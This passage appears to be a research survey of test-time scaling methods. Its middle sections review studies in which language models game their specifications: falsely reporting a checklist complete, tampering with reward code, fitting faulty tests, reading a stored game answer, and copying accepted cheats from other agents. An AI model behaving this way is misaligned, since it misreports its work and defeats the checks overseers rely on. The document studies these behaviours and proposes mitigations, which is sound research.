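In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model revise a single solution repeatedly. Each prompt includes the model's full last solution, labelled neutrally as a previous attempt, and an instruction to solve the problem independently. Their full method, recursive self-improvement at test time, also trains the model on its revised solutions. Over ten rounds, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose from 53.8% to 63.6%, which was 2.1 points better than a majority vote using about the same number of tokens.

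The comparison with three other prompts is more revealing than the headline figure.

| What the model has in view | Wrong answers repaired per round | Right answers spoiled per round | Accuracy after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its whole last solution, presented neutrally | 3.8% | 2.0% | 63.6% |
| The same, with instructions to check and correct it | 2.1% | 1.2% | 60.4% |
| Only its last final answer | 7.0% | 4.0% | 59.3% |
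| A solution to an unrelated problem | 14.4% | 13.8% | 50.6% |

An attempt in which the model sees an unrelated solution is close to an independent sample. Such attempts turned a wrong answer into a right one nearly four times as often as revision did. Part of the difference is probably a selection effect, because the revision loop keeps its right answers and its remaining wrong answers are on harder problems. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that seeing the previous solution helped the model find new answers. The loop did better because it seldom lost a right answer.

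An example from Wu and colleagues fits this reading. On a problem about repeatedly halving pieces of a stick, the vote chose a wrong answer that appeared in three of 11 independent attempts. The loop reached the right answer, 63/256, in its last round, but two of the independent attempts had also found it. The loop therefore did better than the vote, but it didn't find an answer that sampling had missed.

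Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, compared several methods at the same cost per problem and found that the best method depended on the model. They used 50 expert-knowledge questions from HLE and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In their best-of-n, the model itself read summaries or programs from all the attempts and chose one. In aggregation, it read them and wrote a new answer.

| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Repeated self-refinement | Best-of-n | Aggregation |
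|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, HLE | 42.7% | 54.0% | 37.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT OSS 120B, HLE | 45.3% | 44.0% | 53.3% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HLE | 62.0% | 64.0% | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LiveCodeBench | 81.3% | 90.0% | 78.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT OSS 120B, LiveCodeBench | 86.7% | 73.3% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, LiveCodeBench | 98.7% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Self-refinement scored 11 to 17 points higher than best-of-n with Gemma, but 4 to 15 points lower with the other two models. Gemma's best-of-n did worse than a single answer, so Gemma must have been bad at choosing among its own attempts, which made best-of-n a weak baseline for that model. With only 50 problems per benchmark, the smaller differences are weak evidence.

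### Agents that work for hours

An agent that runs programs or submits work to a grader gets new information with every attempt, so it has more to learn from than a model rereading its own text. On open-ended tasks, though, its best score would rise with more attempts even if it learned nothing, because each attempt is another chance to do well.

There is a simple way to calculate how much of a rise to expect from luck alone. Suppose one contestant makes k_a independent attempts at a task, another makes k_b from the same distribution of scores, and ties never happen. Each of the k_a + k_b attempts is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first contestant wins with probability

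k_a / (k_a + k_b)

On the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, a lead of d points corresponds to a winning probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Setting the two expressions equal gives

d = 400 · log₁₀(k_a / k_b)

An agent that only sampled would therefore gain 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 120 for every doubling. An agent that learns from its attempts should gain more.

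A two-week AtCoder programming contest from 2022 allows one comparison between models and people. Contestants wrote a program that draws rectangles on a grid, aiming for the highest possible score, and nobody knows the best solution. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the problem in five 24-hour runs. They improved quickly in the first few hours but levelled off within the day, by which point they were gaining less than repeated sampling would predict. The top human contestants started more slowly but kept improving over the two weeks and finished far ahead. The comparison covers only one problem, and newer models have come out since.

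ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) includes a more direct test, on tasks such as scientific analysis, software engineering and formal proofs. Agents can test their work locally and submit it to a hidden grader for feedback. On 17 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 worked either for 12 continuous hours or in six two-hour runs from scratch, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the best of the shorter runs averaged 36.1.

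This result clearly favours accumulated experience over restarts, at least when the time is divided this way. Two six-hour attempts might have done better than six two-hour attempts, because a short attempt may end before a large task is finished. The agents also kept their files and the grader's feedback during a continuous run, so the test doesn't measure the effect of revising text alone.

For example, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational-wave detection from the raw data. Over 12 hours and 224 submissions, it raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0, though only 27 submissions improved that score by at least 0.1 points. When the feedback showed that its estimates of the two black holes' speed and separation were the weakest part, it concentrated on those and raised their score from 64.2 to 89.0 within an hour. An agent that started afresh after every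 submission would have had to get all the parts right in a single attempt.

Across all 134 tasks, the average best score after t hours closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the average reaches half of it, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. Gains slow down as the ceiling approaches. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. The same kind of curve fitted runs of up to 72 hours on 18 of the tasks. A smooth curve isn't itself evidence of learning, since averages over repeated samples are smooth too.

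Newer models improved faster within a run. On 18 tasks where all the models started at about the same level, the gain over two hours was roughly eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (released April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (released September 2025). A larger share of the later models' submissions improved their best score, so their more frequent submissions don't fully explain the difference.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, had less success with long runs. They made agents continue past the point where they would have stopped on web search, programming, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and sometimes fell from the start. Advice from a GPT-5 verifier raised the scores of two weaker models but didn't prevent the plateau. By contrast, going from one independent attempt to four raised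 the chance of at least one success by about 50% in relative terms, although the agents often failed to pick the successful attempt.

The two sets of results differ partly because the scoring methods differ. *EdgeBench* records the best score so far, which can never fall, while Li and colleagues score the final result, so an agent that replaces a right answer with a wrong one loses credit for it. Li and colleagues also used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

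Some tasks need a long attempt simply because they involve a lot of work. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens that agents could use and found that about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Some needed up to 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Thirty separate attempts of a million tokens each would use as many tokens as one 30-million-token run, but each would end far too early to complete the attack.

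Bigger token budgets helped newer models more than older ones. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that recent frontier models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased it from about two hours to about 14. The larger budget allowed both longer attempts and more chances to recover from mistakes, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of learning from earlier attempts. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute does little where an agent can't check its own work.

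## Specification gaming found by repeated reflection on a reward

An agent that gets a score after every attempt can use the scores to work out what the task needs, but also what will pass the grader, which may be something the task's author never intended. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested whether such feedback brings out specification gaming that a model almost never shows in a single attempt.

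### The checklist task

The experiment used four OpenAI models from 2024: gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. In the main task, a user is running an expensive training experiment and asks the model to confirm that every item on a pre-launch checklist was done. Some items that were the model's job were not done. The model gets a reward of 1 for falsely recording the checklist as complete and −1 for honestly recording it as incomplete.

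After a low reward, the program shows the model its score and asks it to reflect on how to do better. The model then tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context. This sequence, called a rollout, ends at the first high reward or when the attempts run out. Where a limit is reported, it is ten attempts for gpt-4o-mini and five for gpt-4o.

The table shows how often the models gamed two of the tasks in single attempts, without reflection.

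| Model | Single attempts | Falsely reported the checklist complete | Tampered with the reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 10,240 | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-4o | 1,024 | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 256 | 1.1% | 0% |

With reflection, gpt-4o-mini gamed the checklist in 2% of its rollouts, and the other models did so in up to 97% of theirs. The more capable models tended to game it more often and in fewer rounds. The rates for gpt-4o-mini come from 512 rollouts, and the rates for each o1 model come from only 32, with each set run three times.

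Reward tampering was the most serious behaviour tested. The model had to answer a question that it couldn't answer from its files, and it could get a high reward only by rewriting the code that calculated it. Neither gpt-4o nor gpt-4o-mini did this with reflection alone. By the 3/n rule, a rate of up to 0.6% per rollout is still consistent with seeing no cases in 512 rollouts. McKee-Reid and colleagues didn't try reflection with the o1 models on this task.

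### How much reflection added

Part of the increase comes from having more tries. By the 3/n rule, gpt-4o-mini's chance of success on a single try is at most about 0.03%, so ten independent tries would succeed at least once at most about 0.3% of the time. If each rollout had ten attempts, the measured 2% is at least about seven times that rate.

If p were at its upper limit, about 70 independent attempts would match ten attempts with reflection, which is a useful but not dramatic reduction in attempts. The true p could be far lower, which would make the reduction far larger, and the data don't put an upper limit on how large it could be.

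Extra tries explain much less of the 97%. A model would have to game the specification in about 30% of single attempts to reach 97% in ten independent tries. Ten independent tries would give about 10% for o1-mini, the only o1 model with a published single-attempt rate.

The experiment doesn't separate the several possible causes of the rest of the increase. A later attempt has in its context the failed attempt, including what the model learned about the files, along with the reward and a request to do better. The system prompt had told the models that helpful, honest and harmless answers score well, so a low score was evidence that the honest answer was somehow wrong. Under the mixture-of-policies account, the low score shifted weight towards policies that answer differently. The model also had only two possible answers, so once it knew that one scored badly, the other was the obvious one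 to try. Runs that showed the score without asking for reflection, or asked for another attempt without showing the score, would have helped to tell these effects apart.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also warn that the models were often not coherently deceptive. In some transcripts, the model tried to complete the missing items itself, although, according to the prompt, it was too late to do so.

The bigger limitation is that the models could succeed at these tasks only by gaming them. An honest answer never ended a rollout, so the loop kept prompting the model for a better one until it gamed the task or ran out of attempts. Most real tasks also have an honest route to a high score. As with tests that accept wrong programs, a loop that stops at the first high score then ends on the exploit with probability g/(g + h), where g and h are the chances per round of finding the exploit and the honest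 solution. In the checklist task h was zero, so every success was gaming. A 2% rate over ten attempts corresponds to a g of about 0.2% per round. If the honest solution had a 20% chance per round, only about 1% of successful rollouts would end in gaming. The exploit becomes more likely than the honest solution when a problem is so hard that h is smaller than g.

### Training on what reflection finds

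A behaviour found during search normally disappears when the conversation ends, but it can become permanent if developers train on the results. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested this with *expert iteration*, which samples answers, keeps those with a high reward and trains the model on them. They trained gpt-4o-mini on four tasks in turn: agreeing with a user's philosophical views, praising bad poetry, and two versions of the checklist task. They used reward tampering only as a test.

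One version of the method collected its training examples from single attempts, and the other collected them from rollouts of up to five attempts with reflection. Both versions had the same output-token budget. After training, every test used single attempts without reflection.

In two of the three runs trained on reflective rollouts, the model very rarely rewrote its reward function without reflecting first. It never did this after training on single attempts, so training with reflection had helped to produce the tampering.

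The comparison rests on only three runs per method, and not all of them finished. A run stopped early if a task yielded fewer than ten training examples. Two of the three reflective runs completed all four tasks, and both showed the behaviour being compared. Only one of the three single-attempt runs completed them, and it did not show the behaviour. An earlier draft of *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that, in this single-attempt run, training on 19 examples from the first checklist task was enough to make the model game the second in 85% of attempts. This suggests that reflection mattered mainly because it supplied the first few examples more reliably, after which training could make gaming frequent.

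Ordinary reinforcement learning may raise the rate of gaming too. On Thaman's benchmark, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model with extra reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this comparison suggestive and warns that such rates depend on the task and the software around the model.

### Scores that rise without an exploit

A loop can also inflate its score without finding any particular trick. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a language model edit college application essays, using different prompts to make it act as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Three people with a background in the humanities then graded each essay by the same rubric, without seeing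 the other versions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. This is the same over-optimisation seen in best-of-n, but here five revisions were enough to produce it.

Pan and colleagues traced much of the inflation to the conversation history. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without that history, gave scores close to the human ones. They also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. When both saw the same history, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the two saw different amounts, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them had more context than in the one-round condition. They suspect that the shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. The judge might also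 have been rewarding essays for following its own earlier advice.

GPT-4 showed a milder effect, and the human scores for its later essays were rising. The study used only 23 original essays, and both models are now old. Even so, its lesson is easy to apply. A fresh copy of the judge, with no access to the conversation, should give the final score.

### Feedback loops with newer models

More recent studies mostly use programming tasks, where researchers can plant a fault in the tests and see how a model responds. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A program could then pass only by violating the instructions, which the models were explicitly told not to do.

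This setup measures the effect of the feedback loop more directly, because the same models worked with and without repeated submissions. On GitHub issues with contradictory tests, allowing up to ten submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. On the original, solvable issues, it raised the honest success rate from 80% to 83%.

An increase of five points is small compared with the results from the checklist task. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of cheating, at least one in ten submissions would have cheated in 98% of cases. The chance evidently varied widely between models and issues, and where a model hadn't cheated at first, more feedback seldom changed that. Cheating also wasn't rare here to begin with, so the loop had less of it left to uncover.

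The wording of the prompt mattered far more. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of a set of contest problems when given loose instructions, and on 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the GitHub issues, giving GPT-5 a way to abandon the task and ask for human help reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

No honest answer can succeed in *ImpossibleBench* or the checklist task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead used text games that a model can win fairly, and planted an exploit in the files around them. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier games. The answer was stored in a file that they could find. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first read the file. After that, they almost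 always read it again.

Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive". A simpler explanation is that a model that knows where the answer is has little reason to go back to guessing. Either way, the exploit works like the attractors in revision loops. Two other models never read the file in this experiment. Whether reading it was cheating is debatable, because the game's prompt didn't forbid opening other files. In a related test on three games, explicitly banning hacking made it less common in every model but didn't eliminate it.

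Roth and colleagues found more hacking in harder games, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier issues. The formula g/(g + h) may explain the difference. A harder game lowers h, the chance of winning honestly, but leaves the planted exploit as easy as before. In *ImpossibleBench*, h is zero at every level of difficulty, and a complicated project may make the cheat harder to write.

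A refinement loop can also lower the true reward when the model is trying to do what the user asked. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems and left the other tests correct. The model wrote a program, saw one failing test, and revised the program over several rounds. Hidden, correct tests measured the true reward.

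Accuracy on the hidden tests fell for all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's accuracy kept falling from round to round, although it kept rising on the same kind of problem when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to break its program to satisfy a wrong test and then repair it when a correct test came up. Few of the errors were shortcuts such as storing the expected answer for a particular input. For most models, the most common error was a program that no longer followed the problem's instructions, as if the model had reinterpreted them to fit the faulty test. Such errors are harder to spot than a stored answer because the code looks like a real attempt to solve the problem.

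Training changed how much the models relied on the tests. The score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to revise programs fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over the rounds. The score of a version whose training also included wrong tests rose by 2.8 points, to 50.5%. This version did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, probably because it had become less likely to act on feedback.

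### When the search prefers the exploit

In the experiments so far, the model decides what to try next. A search program that chooses between versions adds another route to gaming, because it can discard honest work the model has already produced. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent had to write a C compiler, and a search program kept the version that passed the most visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. The search instead chose a version that looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The exploit had to appear only once to be selected, because no honest version scored higher.

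Zhao and colleagues also tracked the difference between visible and hidden scores during the search, over 30 large programming tasks. More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. They call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but that name is too strong, because deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together, which is poor engineering more than gaming. The gap can also widen without any gaming, because both scores are low at the start of a search and can't differ much until the visible score rises.

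### Cheats that spread between agents

Some systems run many agents at once and let them read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when one agent in such a system cheats. Each agent was given a programming problem from *ImpossibleBench* with one faulty test. It was told not to write code to fit the tests, and it could report the fault. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

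Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The share was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% among agents whose shared record contained only honest work.

Vaid then varied what the agents saw, which separates some of the influences that the checklist experiment mixed. All figures in the table are for gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
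|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat marked accepted, presented as the agent's own earlier attempt | 72 of 84 (86%) |
| The same cheat marked accepted, presented as a teammate's | 84 of 84 (100%) |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked rejected by an AI reviewer | 59 of 172 (34%) |

One sentence about how the scoring worked raised cheating from 6% to 44%, with no earlier attempt in the context and no request to reflect. Much of the apparent effect of reflection in the checklist task may therefore come from knowledge of the reward, though the models and tasks are different. The result for an agent's own earlier attempt is most relevant to revision loops, where a model will probably repeat a cheat that earned a high score and is still in the context.

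The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Even when a cheat is rejected, the next agent can see from it how to pass the faulty test, which no correct program can pass.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so clearing the context removed most of the effect, much as using a fresh judge did in the essay experiment.

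Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a bad example in the prompt doesn't affect every model the same way. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of developers may depend on the setting.

A shared record can turn a rare discovery into a common behaviour. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit, the chance that at least one of 256 independent agents finds it is about 2.5%. But if one does and the system accepts it, most of the others may use it in the next round. Recursive self-aggregation spreads correct answers through a population in the same way. Vaid's experiments are better evidence that exploits spread than that agents find rare ones, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and the behaviour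 was not especially rare in agents working alone.

Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

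Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

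## Tree search and evolutionary search with intermediate scores

A search that scores only finished answers can find a rare one only if the model gets every step right in a single draw. Checking each step and keeping the right ones, as with the four-step proof in the first section, reduces the number of draws needed, and the reduction grows with the length of the answer. Suppose an answer needs ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, given that the earlier steps are right. Ordinary sampling then needs 10 billion full answers on average, while a search with a reliable check after each step needs about 100 single-step draws.

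For T steps of probability q, the average cost is (1/q)^T whole answers without step checks and T/q single steps with them.

### When the intermediate score is wrong

Suppose the checker passes every right step but also a share f of the wrong ones, and a wrong step ruins everything built on it. A step that passes is then right with probability

q / (q + f(1 − q))

and the finished answer is right with that probability raised to the power T. If an exact checker exists for finished answers, the search can start again after each failure. The table gives the average cost for the ten-step answer.

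| Wrong steps that pass (f) | Chance that a finished answer is right | Steps drawn, including restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100 |
| 1% | 42% | 217 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2,800 |
| 10% | 0.16% | 32,000 |
| 50% | 0.000004% | 460 million |
| 100% | 0.00000001% | 100 billion |

The last row shows ordinary sampling, with draws counted in steps instead of answers. Even a checker that passes half of all wrong steps reduces the number of draws by a factor of about 200. But for any fixed f above zero, the number of draws still grows exponentially with the length of the answer. At f = 1%, each additional step multiplies it by about 1.09, so a 100-step answer takes about 5 million draws, compared with 1,000 for a perfect checker.

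Wrong rejections do less harm if they are random. A checker that rejects half of all correct steps at random only doubles the number of draws needed. But if it always rejects a step that the answer needs, the search never finds the answer, while independent sampling would still produce it once in 10 billion draws.

A search guided by intermediate scores can miss a good answer when the steps toward it lower the score first. For example, a programmer who replaces a slow algorithm with a better one may break most of the tests before the new version works. Suppose the replacement takes three changes, each with a probability of 1/10, and the score stays below its starting value until all three are in place. A search that accepts only improvements has to make all three in a single proposal, which has a probability of 1/1,000. To do better, it has to keep some low-scoring programs, even though most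 of them really are bad.

### Tree search

Tree search branches from partial answers and uses scores to decide which branches to extend. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main kinds. Beam search, one of the simplest, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial answers, extends each, and again keeps the best. It can't return to a branch it has dropped.

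Monte Carlo tree search, a core component of the Go program AlphaGo, can return to neglected branches. It follows a path through the tree, adds a new step written by the model, completes the answer from there as a trial, and uses the result to update the average reward of every step on the path. At a partial answer s, it chooses the step a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

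Here Q is the average reward seen after that step, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried that step, and c sets the strength of exploration. With c = 1 and N(s) = 100, a step with an average reward of 0.5 over 60 tries gets a value of about 0.78. A step with an average of 0.2 over five tries gets 1.16, so the search tries that one next.

When success is rare, trial completions provide very little information about which steps are right. In the ten-step example, a trial that starts from a right first step succeeds only once in a billion attempts, so right and wrong first steps both appear worthless. Researchers therefore often use a step-level reward model, which scores a step without completing the answer.

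Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, compared this kind of tree search with majority voting at the same compute budget. They prompted the same Qwen3 model to write the answers and to act as the reward model. A model's scores for its own steps evidently help on some tasks and not on others. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, tree search was better by 3 to 5 percentage points at all three model sizes. On AIME competition mathematics, it was 1.7 points better with the smallest model, no different with the middle one and 3.4 points worse with the largest.

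### How accurate the score has to be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove how accurate a step-level score must be on the hardest tasks. In their setting, the goal of the search is to sample from a target distribution, the prior reweighted by the final reward. The ideal score of a partial answer is the average final reward over all the ways the model might complete it, so a step that looks bad but leads to high reward still scores high.

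An ideal score satisfies the Bellman equation, meaning that the score of a partial answer equals the average score after one more step. The *Bellman error* ε measures how far a real reward model departs from this. If the model scores a partial answer 0.20 but the average score one step later is 0.22, the two differ by a factor of 1.1, so ε is at least 0.1. Zhu and Lu require the two scores to stay within a factor of 1 + ε of each other at every partial answer.

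Their lower bound on the running time for answers of T steps is proportional to

(1 + ε)^(2T/3)

| Bellman error (ε) | Factor for 100 steps | Factor for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.07 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 760 |
| 5% | 26 | 130 trillion |
| 10% | 570 | 4 × 10²⁷ |

The theorem covers every method that learns about the task only by drawing next steps from the model and querying the score, and that returns only answers made of steps it has drawn. On every task that meets the conditions, the method must also give each set of answers a probability within 1/3 of its target. Finally, no single step may change the score by more than a factor of L. This condition excludes the pass-or-fail checker in the ten-step example, whose score drops to zero after a wrong step, though the amount of search needed there follows the same pattern.

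The bound is a worst case. Zhu and Lu prove it with specially built tasks in which the score does not distinguish the good answers from a vast number of others. A real reward model may make its errors where they matter less.

The exponential disappears when ε is at most a constant divided by T. This means errors of around 1% per step for a 100-step answer and 0.1% for a 1,000-step answer. Zhu and Lu show that, under this condition, *sequential Monte Carlo* takes time at most proportional to L⁶T²/δ, where δ is the permitted distance from the target. This method extends a group of partial answers one step at a time, copying the promising ones and dropping others at random according to their scores.

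A polynomial running time can still be long. If a correct step can raise the score tenfold (L = 10), the L⁶ factor alone is a million. A second method proposes complete answers and accepts or rejects each one using a rule that exactly corrects for errors in the step scores. Its guaranteed running time grows roughly as L·T³.

### An AlphaEvolve-style loop

Evolutionary search also takes smaller steps, but its intermediate results are complete programs that already run and have scores. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, keeps a population of such programs. In each round, it picks a parent program, usually one with a high score, and a language model proposes a change to it. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the new program, which then joins the population and may become a parent itself.

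Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of this loop, on a problem about grids of zeros and ones. A grid is valid if no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine of their intersections. The Zarankiewicz number for a given grid size is the largest number of ones a valid grid can hold. Any valid grid therefore proves a lower bound, and it settles the number if its count of ones matches a proven upper bound.

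Each program outputs two grids. The first must be valid, and it scores one point for each 1 it contains. Its score doubles if it equals the best grid so far and quadruples if it beats that grid. The second grid may break the rules, and it scores up to half a point for having fewer violations than a random grid with the same number of 1s. This gives some credit to promising but invalid grids, though half a point does little more than break ties on the first grid.

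The search determined the value for three of the 44 grid sizes where it was unknown (116, 121 and 132 ones) and gave lower bounds for the other 41. These sizes had no earlier lower bounds for comparison, so seven other sizes with known values are a better test of the method. The search found the best grid for four of those seven, which suggests that a fair number of the 41 bounds are also below the true value.

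Each size cost about $15 to $30 and took at least 300 proposed changes. Cheap models wrote most of the early programs, but the loop needed Claude Opus 4.6 to get close to the upper bounds. Two of the seven programs that reached a known optimum did little more than print a finished grid, so there the loop had found a good grid but not a general way to construct one.

### Refining the best program or a neglected one

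A loop that always refines its best program can spend the whole budget on a dead end. In 2024, Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, treated this choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Let h be the share of tests that a program passes, and N the number of times the model has tried and failed to repair it. Their method, REx, represents the chance that the next repair succeeds by the distribution

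Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

where C sets how much the test results count. The method draws a random number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest one. The mean of the distribution is (1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N). With C = 10, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts at 0.75, and one that passes 60% starts at 0.58. After four failed repairs, the first has fallen to 0.56, so the neglected program becomes the more likely choice.

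REx typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer model calls than other ways of choosing which program to refine next, when tested on competition programming, visual puzzles and a software verification task. It usually solved only slightly more problems in the end, and it did not reduce the number of calls on easy programming problems.

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, tested the value of refinement with REx on 400 puzzles from the original ARC-AGI set. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 5.6% of the puzzles with 6,000 independent programs per puzzle, and 14.3% with 3,000 independent programs and 3,000 refinements. The largest model, with 123 billion parameters, gained 6.5 percentage points. The models could use the outputs of failed programs when refining, but not when writing independent programs.

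Some systems divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. *AdaEvolve* (2026) gives more of the budget to islands that have recently improved and starts new ones when all have stalled. If that doesn't help, a separate model call proposes a different kind of algorithm. Each island also explores more when its progress slows, but this effect is probably less important than the other mechanisms, because under the printed formula the share of exploratory changes falls only from 70% to about 65% even if every change improves the best score by 10%.

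Refinement changes one program at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues' *bidirectional evolutionary search* can also combine parts of two candidates. In the ten-step example, suppose that the last five steps don't depend on the first five. Finding each half takes about 100,000 draws, so finding both and joining them takes about 200,000 instead of 10 billion. This works only if the search can recognise each half. The method therefore has the model divide the task into sub-goals, scores each candidate on them, and favours combining candidates that cover different sub-goals.

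Xu and colleagues argue that answers written straight through nearly always have a typical overall probability under the model, while spliced answers can be far more unusual, though not necessarily correct. Much of the method's benefit comes from the sub-goal scores. In a training experiment on logic puzzles, the method without these scores matched or did worse than a baseline that had no such search.

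Xu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 on packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Adding it to an existing system, ShinkaEvolve, raised the average over three runs from 2.478 to 2.623, and the best run reached 2.632, just below the human record of 2.634. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.635 with much more compute, and *AdaEvolve* reports 2.636. OpenEvolve averaged 2.418, and its runs varied widely. According to *AdaEvolve*, OpenEvolve gets stuck on this problem unless a person stops it after 100 rounds and restarts it with different settings.

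### Training during the search or keeping notes

TTT-Discover changes the model as well as the programs, using reinforcement learning to train the model on its own attempts at the single problem it is trying to solve. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover's training objective, which weights an attempt with reward R in proportion to e^(βR). A large β concentrates training on the few best attempts, which suits discovery because only the best answer matters.

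*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training with written notes and keeps the model's parameters fixed. Every few rounds, the model writes down practical lessons from failed programs and the ideas behind successful changes, and later prompts include the relevant notes. The paper compares this method with TTT-Discover and a similar system, ThetaEvolve, on five mathematical tasks. The table gives the best scores for five of the comparisons.

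| Task and model | Better score | Neither | Training | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, GPT OSS 120B | Lower | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, GPT OSS 120B | Lower | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, GPT OSS 120B | Higher | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, Qwen3-8B | Lower | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
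| Largest determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix, distilled Qwen3-8B | Higher | 0.571085 | 0.5764 | 0.579938 |

Notes gave the best score in every comparison. For TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B, notes also cut computation by 83% to 85% and running time by about half, not counting the time spent evaluating programs. Training alone didn't always beat using neither training nor notes, as the fourth row shows.

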